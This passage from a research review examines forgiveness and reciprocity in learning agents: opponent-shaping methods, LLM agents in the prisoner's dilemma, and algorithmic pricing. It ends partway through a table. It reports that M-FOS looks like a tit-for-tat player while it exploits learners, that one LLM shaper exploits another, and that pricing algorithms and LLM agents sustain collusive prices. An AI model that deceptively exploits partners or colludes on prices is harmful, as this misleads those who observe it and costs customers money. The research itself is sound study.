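| **LOLA** | −2.09 | −1.30 | −1.09 |

Against M-FOS, a naive learner does worse than the −2 it could guarantee itself by always defecting. M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative, then exploits that cooperation by alternating between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner improves its policy only a little at a time, so it never adapts quickly enough to keep up with the switches. Anyone who measured M-FOS's policy during the tit-for-tat phase would mistake it for an ordinary conditional cooperator.

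Lu and colleagues also let the partner see M-FOS's next policy and find the best reply to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, this time with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. They believe M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover this strategy.

Two M-FOS agents that trained together scored −1.01 and largely played tit-for-tat. This required a schedule in which each agent first faced naive learners and then met the other M-FOS agent increasingly often. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes how training against naive learners commonly leads M-FOS to exploit them, while training against another shaper leads to reciprocity.

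The training algorithm also affects the result. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but when trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, M-FOS earned −1.03 and LOLA earned −1.02. Lu and colleagues report the better of the two results for M-FOS, so the table shows what M-FOS can achieve, not its typical result.

### Advantage Alignment

LOLA's calculations grow with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for very large networks. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced opponent shaping to a simple change in the training signal. It uses advantages, where an advantage is the amount by which a move turns out better than the player could expect on average in that situation. In place of the agent's own advantage in round t, training uses

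$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t,$$

where A¹ is the agent's advantage, A² is the partner's, γ is the weight on the future and β sets the strength of shaping. Moves with a positive A* become more likely. The bracket adds up how the agent's earlier rounds turned out, with recent rounds counting most.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the partner, and βγ is 1. If earlier rounds have gone well and the bracket is +1, A* is −1 + 2 = 1, and cooperation becomes more likely. If they have gone badly and the bracket is −1, A* is −1 − 2 = −3, and cooperation becomes less likely.

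This rule does not obviously favour leniency. An advantage measures how far an outcome departs from what the agent expected, so once the agent expects cooperation, further cooperative rounds produce an advantage of zero. A long history of cooperation therefore does not offset a single defection.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions. They also prove that their shaping term vanishes if both agents already play a Nash equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is such an equilibrium, so the method has to steer learners away from it before they settle into it.

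In Duque and colleagues' experiment, a recurrent network that saw the full history played games of 16 rounds. Its rate of cooperation after each outcome, averaged over ten training runs, "closely resembles tit-for-tat", though the paper gives these rates only as a bar chart. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, tried to reproduce the chart and failed in all six runs. They had to rebuild the experiment without its original code or payoffs, which may explain the failure. Still, the tit-for-tat result is less secure than LOLA's, which they did reproduce.

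### Learning rules that come out of training

In the methods above, researchers worked out how an agent should learn or trained a network to choose its policies. Learning-aware policy gradients (COALA-PG), a 2025 method, instead train a network that remembers many successive games against a learning partner. The network adapts from its own history without a model of how the partner learns. Lee and colleagues' reconstruction learned to shape naive learners but did not reproduce the original results with a mixed pool of opponents. The version in their prisoner's dilemma tournament had trained only against naive learners. It came last of nine methods, averaging 1.54 points a round with Axelrod's payoffs, but because of its limited training, this score is weak evidence about whether the method can produce reciprocity.

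Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, searches for a learning rule. After each match of 20 rounds, a network takes the agent's record of the match and outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's chance of cooperating in each situation. Training adjusts the network to maximise the agent's total payoff over a "lifetime" of 100 matches, with the agent carrying what it learned in each match into the next. At first, 40% of the training weight goes to copies of the agent, 40% to naive learners, and the rest to players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Later stages add opponents trained specifically to exploit the rule.

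The rule that emerged, DUOS, cooperated far more with a copy of itself than with a naive learner. After 50 matches against DUOS, a naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of rounds by the end. During training, however, each copy received credit for the average of the two payoffs, so the search directly rewarded cooperation between copies.

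The naive learner is the forgiving player here. DUOS must have exploited it in at least 76% of the final rounds, and the naive learner defected in only 7%, so the naive learner's forgiveness rate was at least 0.9. A high forgiveness rate can therefore be a sign that a player is being successfully exploited.

DUOS's final policy alone does not explain why the naive learner cooperated. When Lee and colleagues replayed the lifetimes with that policy fixed from the start, the naive learner ended up cooperating in only 14.1% of rounds. It had learned to cooperate in response to how DUOS's behaviour changed from match to match. A forgiveness rate measured at the end of training would not capture these changes. Lee and colleagues report how often the players cooperated, but not their probabilities of cooperating after each outcome.

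DUOS won the prisoner's dilemma tournament with an average payoff of 2.18, although it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. Tit-for-tat also won Axelrod's tournaments on total payoff rather than by beating individual opponents.

### Choosing partners

Agents can also learn reciprocity without predicting how others will learn, if they can choose whom to play. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave each agent two networks that learned only from that agent's own payoffs. One network picked a partner after seeing every other agent's last move, and the other decided whether to cooperate with that partner. Agents could not refuse to play when chosen.

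Agents paired at random learned to defect. When agents could choose their partners, they first learned to pick cooperative ones and exploit them. Cooperators still benefited, because others chose them more often and some of those encounters went well. After about 5,000 episodes, agents began to defect against partners who had defected last time. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome at about 10,000 episodes, and after 15,000 most agents played tit-for-tat.

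Unlike in the usual tit-for-tat, an agent here responds to its partner's last move even if that move was against a different agent. Because the networks saw only that one move and did not deliberately randomise, they could learn only four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and its reverse. They could not learn to forgive a third of defections or to ignore a first offence. A defector could regain its reputation with one cooperative move.

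Punishing also made an agent less likely to be chosen by others, because an agent that defected against a defector looked like a defector itself in the next round. Unconditional cooperators avoided this problem and often earned the most, while the punishers protected them from exploitation. The standing rule in contrite tit-for-tat would solve the problem, but these agents had no way to record whether a defection was justified.

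### Language models trained by reward

Language models, by contrast, often start out cooperative because of their earlier training, but training on reward can quickly remove this tendency. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models independently in the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing goods. They called the moves A and B so that the models would not recognise the dilemma. In all three games, average rewards fell to the level reached when both players act greedily. After training, the models could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning effort.

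Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one language model could shape another. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, ended in mutual defection when they trained independently, earning 1.00 each. The researchers then made one copy a shaper. Its partner updated after every game of 20 rounds, but the shaper updated only after five such games and received a running count of all outcomes. The shaper averaged 3.96 a round and its partner 0.10.

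The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it further. Partners that started out less cooperative needed encouragement for longer, but they ended up almost as badly off. By the end, the shaper was exploiting a cooperating partner in nearly every round, so the partner's forgiveness rate was close to 1. The partner could have guaranteed a payoff of at least 1 per round by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues measured these payoffs after both models had stopped learning, so it is unclear how long the partner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

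In another version, they raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome. Every run then ended in mutual cooperation, with rewards of 5.88 for the shaper and 2.86 for its partner. The shaper no longer had any reason to exploit its partner, so this result is not evidence of forgiveness.

Piche and colleagues trained language models with Advantage Alignment. To estimate advantages, they played groups of games from the same random starting conditions and compared each game's payoff with the average of the others. The models trained against current and older versions of themselves so that they would not adapt to a single opponent. They learned to cooperate with one another and punish greedy players. A naive learner trained against a fixed copy of one of these models failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation.

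These models became more cooperative and harder to exploit, but they are not necessarily forgiving. A fixed player using grim trigger could also teach a learner to cooperate, because each new game starts with no record of past defections. To find out whether the models are forgiving, one would have to test whether they resume cooperating within a game after their partner defects and then stops.

Another approach rewards moral conduct directly. Garcia Segura and colleagues cite work by Tennant and colleagues (2025) that uses games of this kind to train language models towards moral aims. Whether such training makes a model forgiving depends on which responses to a partner's defection are rewarded. A penalty for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated would discourage exploitation, but it would not specify how to respond to a defection. Rewarding the pair's total payoff makes cooperation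 the best move whatever the partner does, which produces unconditional cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave their shaper this second kind of reward, the stable outcome became one in which the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

### Recovery after mistakes

Hardly any of this work tests whether agents forgive an accidental defection, which is where forgiveness would matter most. Foerster, Lu, Lee, Garcia Segura and their colleagues evaluated their agents without flipping any moves, and the prisoner's dilemma that Duque, Piche and their colleagues describe has no errors either. When a model failed to name a legal move, which happened in about 2% of cases, Garcia Segura and colleagues left the round out of both players' histories, removing one natural source of error.

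The agents' randomness can still cause an occasional slip, but the consequences barely show in short games. Two tit-for-tat players who err 1% of the time would cooperate 92% of the time over the 16 rounds of Duque and colleagues' games, but only half the time in the long run. Foerster and colleagues weighted each round at 0.96 of the one before, so early rounds also count most in their averages. With that weighting, the same pair would score about −1.17, compared with −1.5 in the long run. LOLA agents that learned from sampled games also scored −1.17, so a policy that never forgives could earn a score that good.

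Anastassacos and colleagues come closest to testing noise. Their agents chose at random in 5% of moves, so about one intended cooperation in forty became a defection, and most agents still ended up cooperating. More exploration brought cooperation sooner but left less of it in the end. With too little exploration, the agents never became cooperative, even after twice as many episodes. The researchers measured cooperation across the whole population during training and did not follow individual pairs after an accidental defection. Partner choice may have limited the effects of these defections, since about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last encounter. An agent that defected by accident would then lose some invitations instead of starting a long run of retaliation, whereas two players who cannot change partners do not have this way of limiting retaliation.

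## Pricing algorithms that punish and then return to high prices

Economists who study pricing software often let two learners settle into cooperation, force one to defect for a single period, and record what happens next. Most work on neural networks doesn't include this test. In pricing research, "cooperation" means competing firms keep their prices high, which harms their customers.

### Price competition as a repeated dilemma

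Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 each to make. If each firm maximises its own profit given the other's price, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92. If the firms could choose only these two prices, the demand formula would give the following profits per period, with the firm's own profit first.

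| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 1.92** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **Firm charges 1.47** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. When both firms charge the higher price, customers pay 31% more than under competition and buy 23% less. Forgiveness between the firms also hurts customers, because a price war that never ended would keep prices low.

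As most economists use the word, collusion requires both high prices and a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable. Without such a scheme, prices may be high only because neither firm has noticed that a price cut would raise its profit.

### What happens after a forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learners that chose among 15 prices based on both firms' prices in the previous period. Each learner therefore kept 3,375 estimates, one for each of its 15 prices after each of the 225 possible price pairs. It chose at random at first and explored less over time. A session ended when neither learner's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which typically took hundreds of thousands of periods.

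In the main experiment, the learners' profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This profit gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell to 16% when the researchers cut the weight on future profits from 0.95 to 0.35, and it was also small when the learners had no memory. Both results are consistent with punishment sustaining the high prices, since a learner without memory cannot punish, and a short-sighted one gives little weight to the later losses that punishment would cause.

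The researchers then forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one period before letting it return to its learned strategy. The table shows the average response in sessions that had settled at a price of 1.78.

| Period | Algorithm forced to cut | Other algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| 2 | about 1.55 | about 1.55 |
| Next few periods | gradual rise | gradual rise |
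| Afterwards | 1.78 | 1.78 |

The price war usually ended within five to seven periods. It was mild, with prices staying above the competitive level, but it still made the initial price cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

This counts as forgiving because the algorithms return to cooperation after a spell of punishment, but they are not lenient, since even a first, isolated price cut brings an immediate response. The pattern resembles win-stay, lose-shift in that the algorithm that made the cut also takes part in the punishment. It keeps its price low in period 2, even though its rival's price was still high in period 1.

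Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger, which the learners' own experiments with prices would eventually have set off. The Q-learned strategy in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) is also forgiving, as it punishes a deviation for exactly one period.

### The dispute over whether this is punishment

High prices can arise without any punishment. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes compared two kinds of learner in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* (2022). An asynchronous learner, like the ones above, updates its estimate only for the price it charged. A synchronous learner also works out what other prices would have earned. When the learners gave no weight to future profits, so that retaliation could not deter them, synchronous learning led to competitive prices, but asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level. If a low price did badly when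 an asynchronous learner tried it, the learner may never discover that the price has since become profitable.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied algorithms that operate batteries and likewise concluded that seeming collusion could come from imperfect exploration. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. This would be difficult if the seemingly collusive algorithms punished every profitable deviation.

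Calvano and colleagues replied in 2023 (summarized in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*). They accepted that high prices can be spurious, for instance when learners start with overly optimistic estimates. But they classed the collusion in their 2020 experiment as genuine, because it depended on how much weight the algorithms gave the future and because the algorithms responded to price cuts.

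Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then examined that response by training 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same market and stopping all learning. They reproduced the price war and recovery in nearly every pair. When they instead forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its own price in much the same way, from about 1.78 to 1.51. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had already reported in 2024 that algorithms react this way to price rises. A punishment scheme may respond to any departure from the agreed price, so these reactions don't rule out punishment, even though they look odd for a rule that is supposed to discourage undercutting.

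In 89% of the pairs, all 225 price combinations eventually led back to the same long-run price or cycle. Calvano and colleagues found much the same in 92% of their sessions and described it as restarting cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the return cannot be evidence of punishment if it follows every possible disturbance.

That argument is weaker than it seems, because a pair of players can always return to cooperation and still punish defection enough to make it unprofitable. For example, two players using win-stay, lose-shift, as Bertrand and colleagues' learners came to do, also return to mutual cooperation from every possible outcome, yet with suitable payoffs neither can gain by defecting.

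Calvano and colleagues' argument against a mechanical return has a similar weakness. They observed that after a small price cut, both algorithms cut further before recovering, and they thought a system drifting back to rest would not do this. But a Q-learner's table treats neighbouring prices as unrelated, so there is no reason to expect even a mechanical return to be smooth.

The stronger evidence is about whether deviating is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that a one-period price cut loses money in 92% of pairs. They also calculated each algorithm's best possible plan when its rival's strategy is held fixed, allowing for repeated deviations from the learned strategy. This plan would raise an algorithm's profits by 17.5% on average, and both algorithms were already playing a best response in only one pair.

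Calvano and colleagues reported that about half of their sessions reached an equilibrium, with an average loss of 0.2% from imperfect play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this earlier check covered only single price changes along the usual path, which would reconcile the two results. Their own main experiment also stopped training after two million periods, whether or not the strategies had settled. When they trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4%. This small sample suggests that the learned price war deters a brief price cut but not a rival that plans around it.

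The forgiving behaviour also depends on the particular pair. Unlike a generous tit-for-tat player, which can forgive an opponent it has never met, these algorithms have to learn again with each new partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched algorithms from different training runs, average prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way between competitive and monopoly levels. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched their algorithms with learning switched on, and profit gains dropped from 85% to about 20%, then largely recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

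*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats the learned policies as an implicit code of punishments, but it cites Calvano and colleagues as its evidence. Experiments with a different kind of learner had mixed results. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained neural networks that can set any price within a range and explore more where they are less certain. The networks reached an average profit gain of about 30% within 50,000 periods. In the runs where high prices lasted, they punished price cuts and then returned to their earlier prices, often in small alternating steps that died away.

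A forced price cut was unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests. That figure is hard to interpret because the share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. Another algorithm, PPO, reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices unconditionally, much like the always-cooperate strategy.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software spread after 2017. As Frick recounts, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu found that when nearby competitors also adopted the software, stations' average margins rose gradually over a couple of years, by almost a third. Stations that adopted it alone saw no significant change.

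This pattern makes it unlikely that the software simply helped each station price better on its own, since a lone adopter should then have gained too. The slow rise would also be expected if the algorithms were learning. But researchers cannot tell from margins which strategies the software had learned. Two programs that punish price cuts, two that match each other's prices and two that always charge high prices could all produce the same increase. Telling them apart would require examining the software, which firms rarely disclose, or observing how it responds to an unexpected price cut.

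The timescale also makes the German data hard to compare directly with the simulations. Prices in the data changed about once an hour, so a million periods of Q-learning would take more than a century at that rate, and Frick's 50,000 periods about six years.

### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid this delay because they can set plausible prices without any training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each agent saw the last 100 periods and could leave notes for its next turn. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

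Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions the researchers tried. Instructions that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned that lower prices increase sales, and they brought profits close to the monopoly level. A later version of the paper reports similar results for GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war to test whether this concern affected its pricing. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. This suggests that concern about retaliation helps keep prices high, but it doesn't show that the agents would retaliate.

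Fish and colleagues looked at how firms' prices moved together. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a firm's price fell by about 0.10 for every 1.00 drop in its rival's previous price. They consider this consistent with rewards and punishments. However, a firm that maximises only its current profit would also follow a rival's price cut. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) put this response at 0.29 to 0.44 for every 1.00 drop. They also found a similar correlation, 0.21, between agents told to care only about the current period.

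Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compared its rival's later prices in the copy and the original. Both used the same random seeds, so most differences came from the cut.

Nine language-model agents set prices without further training, and only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It matched a 10% cut in full, a much larger response than current profit would justify, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never acted on it, so an agent's written plans are weak evidence of its strategy.

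Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against three kinds of rival. Afterwards they paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table gives results from the first training run against each kind of rival.

| Rival during training | Profit gain with a copy | Share of a 10% cut that the copy follows |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 10% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 96% | 0% |
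| Rival that often undercuts | 96% | 100% |

The last two agents earned the same profits in different ways. The agent trained against tit-for-tat learned to keep its own price high but not to respond to price cuts, so undercutting its copies was profitable. The agent trained against an undercutting rival learned to match cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable, but this result held in only four of nine training runs.

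These matching agents are also poor at returning to cooperation. Eight periods after a single price cut, the response was still 77% of the cut's size, because two agents that copy each other have no way to return to the old price. Two tit-for-tat players have the same problem after a mistake. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners usually recovered within seven periods.

A heavier price war would have stopped the rival's undercutting altogether, but no language model learned to respond this way without help. In each of the nine runs, the model tried such a war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cut. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, though they had about 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu forced some price wars into the language model's training, it learned to wage them, but mostly in situations like those where they had been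 forced.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient language-model agents kept prices above the competitive level, though some differences between the agents weakened this effect. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered average prices to about 1.04, which is below the competitive level and close to the cost of production.

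## Language models tested on fixed histories and scripted opponents

Researchers can force a pricing program to cut its price to see how its rival reacts to a single defection. They can test how a language model reacts to defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in two ways. One is to describe a past round and ask the model for its next move, repeating this for every possible past round. The other is to have the model play whole games against simple programs such as tit-for-tat and count how often it cooperates after each outcome.

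Questions about fixed histories yield a complete rule but leave out the long record of play that a model would normally see. Games against scripted opponents include that record, but the counts depend heavily on which opponents the model played.

### Five models and their rules

Pal and colleagues put the questions to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. They avoided the game's usual vocabulary in the prompt, calling the moves L and R and stating Axelrod's payoffs in plain sentences. They asked for a single letter with no explanation. Each model answered 50 times for the opening move and 50 times for each possible outcome of the previous round. The table gives the number of cooperative answers, with the model's own previous move first in each heading.

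| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD (exploited) | After DC | After DD | Nearest known rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

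Of the five models, only Llama ever cooperated right after being exploited. Its forgiveness rate of 26% is below one third, the highest rate a generous player can sustain with these payoffs. The other four have a forgiveness rate of zero and differ only in how readily they return to cooperation.

A partner who always defects against Claude's or GPT-5's rule alternately scores 5 and 1, because both rules cooperate again after every mutual defection. The average is 3, the same as for steady cooperation. But if the game can end after any round, the defector does slightly better, because the 5 comes first. Pal and colleagues find that all five rules are Nash equilibria in an endless game, but only GPT-4o's and Llama's still are when the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round.

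Pal and colleagues also calculated the results of fifteen tournaments among the five rules, one for each neutrally worded version of the experiment. Claude's rule won twelve, which they take as a sign that Forgiver does well among language models. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the models almost always open with cooperation and keep cooperating with one another, so they score the same in those pairings. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how each rule responds when Gemini occasionally opens with defection.

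### What one slip does to two copies

Suppose two copies of the same model are cooperating and player A defects by mistake. If neither player makes another mistake, the rules in the table determine what happens next.

| Model | After the slip | Average rounds until both cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Alternating defections, then one round of mutual defection | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mostly alternating defections | 3.9 |
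| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mostly mutual defection, with frequent attempts to restart | 9.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Alternating defections | Never |
| GPT-4o | Mutual defection | Never |

Claude's result may be surprising for a rule called Forgiver. The rule recovers quickly when players take turns, as they did in the study that named it. When both players move at once, the victim of a defection retaliates while the offender goes back to cooperating. The offender has now been exploited and retaliates in turn, as happens between two tit-for-tat players.

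Forgiver does have an advantage over tit-for-tat because any second mistake ends the feud. A mistaken cooperation restores mutual cooperation at once, and a mistaken defection produces mutual defection, after which both players cooperate. When errors are rare, two copies of Forgiver therefore spend half their time feuding and half cooperating. They average 2.75 points a round, compared with 2.25 for tit-for-tat and 3 for uninterrupted cooperation.

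GPT-4o's rule needs both players to cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 10,000 rounds if 1% of moves go wrong.

Under Llama's rule, the feud ends when the victim forgives. After a one-sided defection, the offender cooperates with probability 0.98 and the victim with probability 0.26, so mutual cooperation returns with a probability of about one in four per round. GPT-5's rule ends the feud faster, without any forgiveness by the victim. The offender defects again about half the time, and when both players have defected in the same round, both cooperate in the next. This randomness helps because it breaks the alternation that traps two copies of Claude's rule.

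These calculations are sensitive to small errors in the measured rates. Pal and colleagues' confidence intervals show that zero cooperative answers in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. If Claude forgave 7% of defections, the feud would last about 14 rounds on average instead of indefinitely. The researchers also chose settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable, so a split like Llama's 13 out of 50 may not match its behaviour at the settings most applications use.

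### Adding one more round of history

A question about a single round cannot reveal leniency, but Pal and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the last two rounds in the prompt. After a round of mutual cooperation followed by a defection by the partner, Llama cooperated in 38 of 50 trials. After two defections in a row by the partner, it never cooperated. This is close to tit-for-two-tats, but when the partner defected in the first round of the game, Llama cooperated in only 3 of 50 trials.

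Two copies of this longer Llama rule recover from a slip within two rounds, but a partner can exploit the rule. Against a constant defector, it settles into a cycle of cooperating twice and then defecting once, so the defector earns 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.67 per round. Pal and colleagues accordingly find that Llama's two-round rule is not a Nash equilibrium.

For Claude, the extra round made things worse. The model now defected even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. It also stopped cooperating straight after an unprovoked defection of its own. Here is how two copies would play after A's slip in round 3:

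| Round | 2 | 3 (A slips) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player A** | C | D | D | C | D | D | D | C |
| **Player B** | C | C | D | D | D | C | D | D |

From round 5 the pattern repeats every four rounds. The players take turns trying to restart cooperation, never in the same round, and each averages 1.75 points, compared with 2.5 during a feud under the one-round version of the rule. A rule that a researcher elicits with one-round questions is thus a poor guide to how the same model acts on a slightly longer record, let alone on the long history of a real interaction.

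Pal and colleagues also ran actual games, in which every model played every other model and a copy of itself for ten rounds. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, all the models cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round of each of its games. No model had a chance to respond to a defection, so these games provide no evidence about forgiveness.

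### Changing the payoffs

If a model adjusts its forgiveness sensibly, it should forgive less as cooperation becomes more expensive. Pal and colleagues tested this with a version of the donation form in which the benefit is 10 and the cost rises from 0 to 10. (They add the cost to every payoff so that none is negative, and mutual cooperation always pays 10.)

Claude used Forgiver at every cost below 10. A constant defector facing that rule averages 5 plus the cost per round, which is more than 10 when the cost is above 5. At a cost of 9, the defector would average 14 per round, but Claude gave the same answers as when cooperation was free.

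GPT-5, Gemini and GPT-4o did adapt. At a cost of 1, they cooperated after mutual defection in 49, 36 and 47 trials out of 50, respectively. At a cost of 9, they did so in 24, 0 and 0. Their forgiveness rate was already zero and could not fall, so they adapted only by returning to cooperation less often.

Llama's forgiveness rate showed no clear trend as the cost rose. It was 86% at a cost of 1, 26% at 2, 60% at 3, 10% at 5 and 44% at 8. Llama's rule becomes exploitable at about the same cost as Claude's. A constant defector would earn 9.9 a round against it at a cost of 5 and about 10.6 at a cost of 6.

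The chance that the game will end should also matter. In another set of trials, the prompt gave the probability that the game would stop after each round, from 1% to 50%. Claude again ignored this information. When GPT-5 had exploited its partner, it cooperated less often as the chance of stopping rose, with 43 cooperative answers at 1% and 9 at 50%.

Llama switched to grim trigger when the prompt mentioned any stopping probability, even 1%. The original prompt had said only that the interaction was "over several rounds". A 1% chance of stopping means a game of 100 rounds on average, which gives a player no reason to become unforgiving, so Llama seems to have reacted to the mention of stopping rather than to how likely it was.

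### What one added sentence does

Wording about the model's aims had still larger effects. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" led Claude to defect in every situation, even though the original prompt already stated that each model's final reward was the total number of points it collected. Gemini and GPT-4o defected in every situation except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated 24% and 30% of the time, respectively. Llama switched to grim trigger. Only GPT-5 still returned to cooperation after mutual defection, in 38 of 50 trials.

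Every model except Llama almost always defected when instructed to get more points than the other agent, and all five did when instructed to exploit it. Friendlier instructions made the models defect less, though not uniformly. The table shows the forgiveness rate, the share of trials in which a model cooperated right after being exploited.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
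|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26% |
| Maximise own points | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Think about fair outcomes | 0% | 96% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Keep the other's welfare in mind | 0% | 80% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Collect many points without exploiting | 100% | 4% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| "Be a saint" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With any of the last four sentences in the prompt, all five models always cooperated after mutual defection. The effect of this kind wording on the forgiveness rate depended on the model and the exact phrase. Gemini forgave nearly everything when the prompt mentioned fairness and almost nothing when it mentioned exploitation, while Claude and GPT-4o did the reverse. Llama was the only model that forgave exploitation without encouragement, and each added sentence, including the instruction to be a saint, made it do so less often.

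The first row therefore shows how forgiving each model is under one prompt, rather than its natural level of forgiveness. A developer who adds a routine line about maximising returns could unintentionally stop the model from cooperating.

### Early games against programs

The first studies used models now several generations old. In a study first released in 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten-round games. According to Pal and colleagues, GPT-4 opened with cooperation but never cooperated again after a single defection. Renaming the moves or paying in dollars instead of points made no difference. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 became willing to resume cooperation. This is limited evidence that a model can treat noise as a reason to forgive, as the theory recommends.

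In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, repeating each game 100 times. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving and slow to retaliate as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Above that level, they became much harsher. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated, and its play best matched grim trigger.

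A random opponent ignores what the model does, so neither forgiving nor retaliating can change how it plays, and the highest-scoring strategy is to defect in every round. Llama 3's harshness was therefore the better strategy against the opponents it met, and not necessarily a sign of vindictiveness. The other two models gave up points by forgiving.

Fontana and colleagues also found apparent forgiveness that was a failure to use the record. When Llama 2 played a constant defector and could see the whole history, it began to defect within about ten rounds. Its cooperation then gradually rose, and after round 50 it cooperated fully with a partner that had never cooperated. When the prompt included only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The researchers suggest that the model had trouble extracting useful information from a long prompt and favoured positive words such as "cooperate".

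### The three-model tournament

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, placed language models in evolving populations. Most of their tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player met every other, and successful players multiplied at the expense of weak ones. The models were shown the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round and up to 20 past moves, and had to write a short justification before each move.

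One tournament pitted models from three companies against one another: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three were small and cheap even at the time. The population also included a random player and a Bayesian program, which guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply. Matches had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

| Model | Cooperates after being exploited | After exploiting | After mutual defection | Copies at start and end |
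|---|---|---|---|---|
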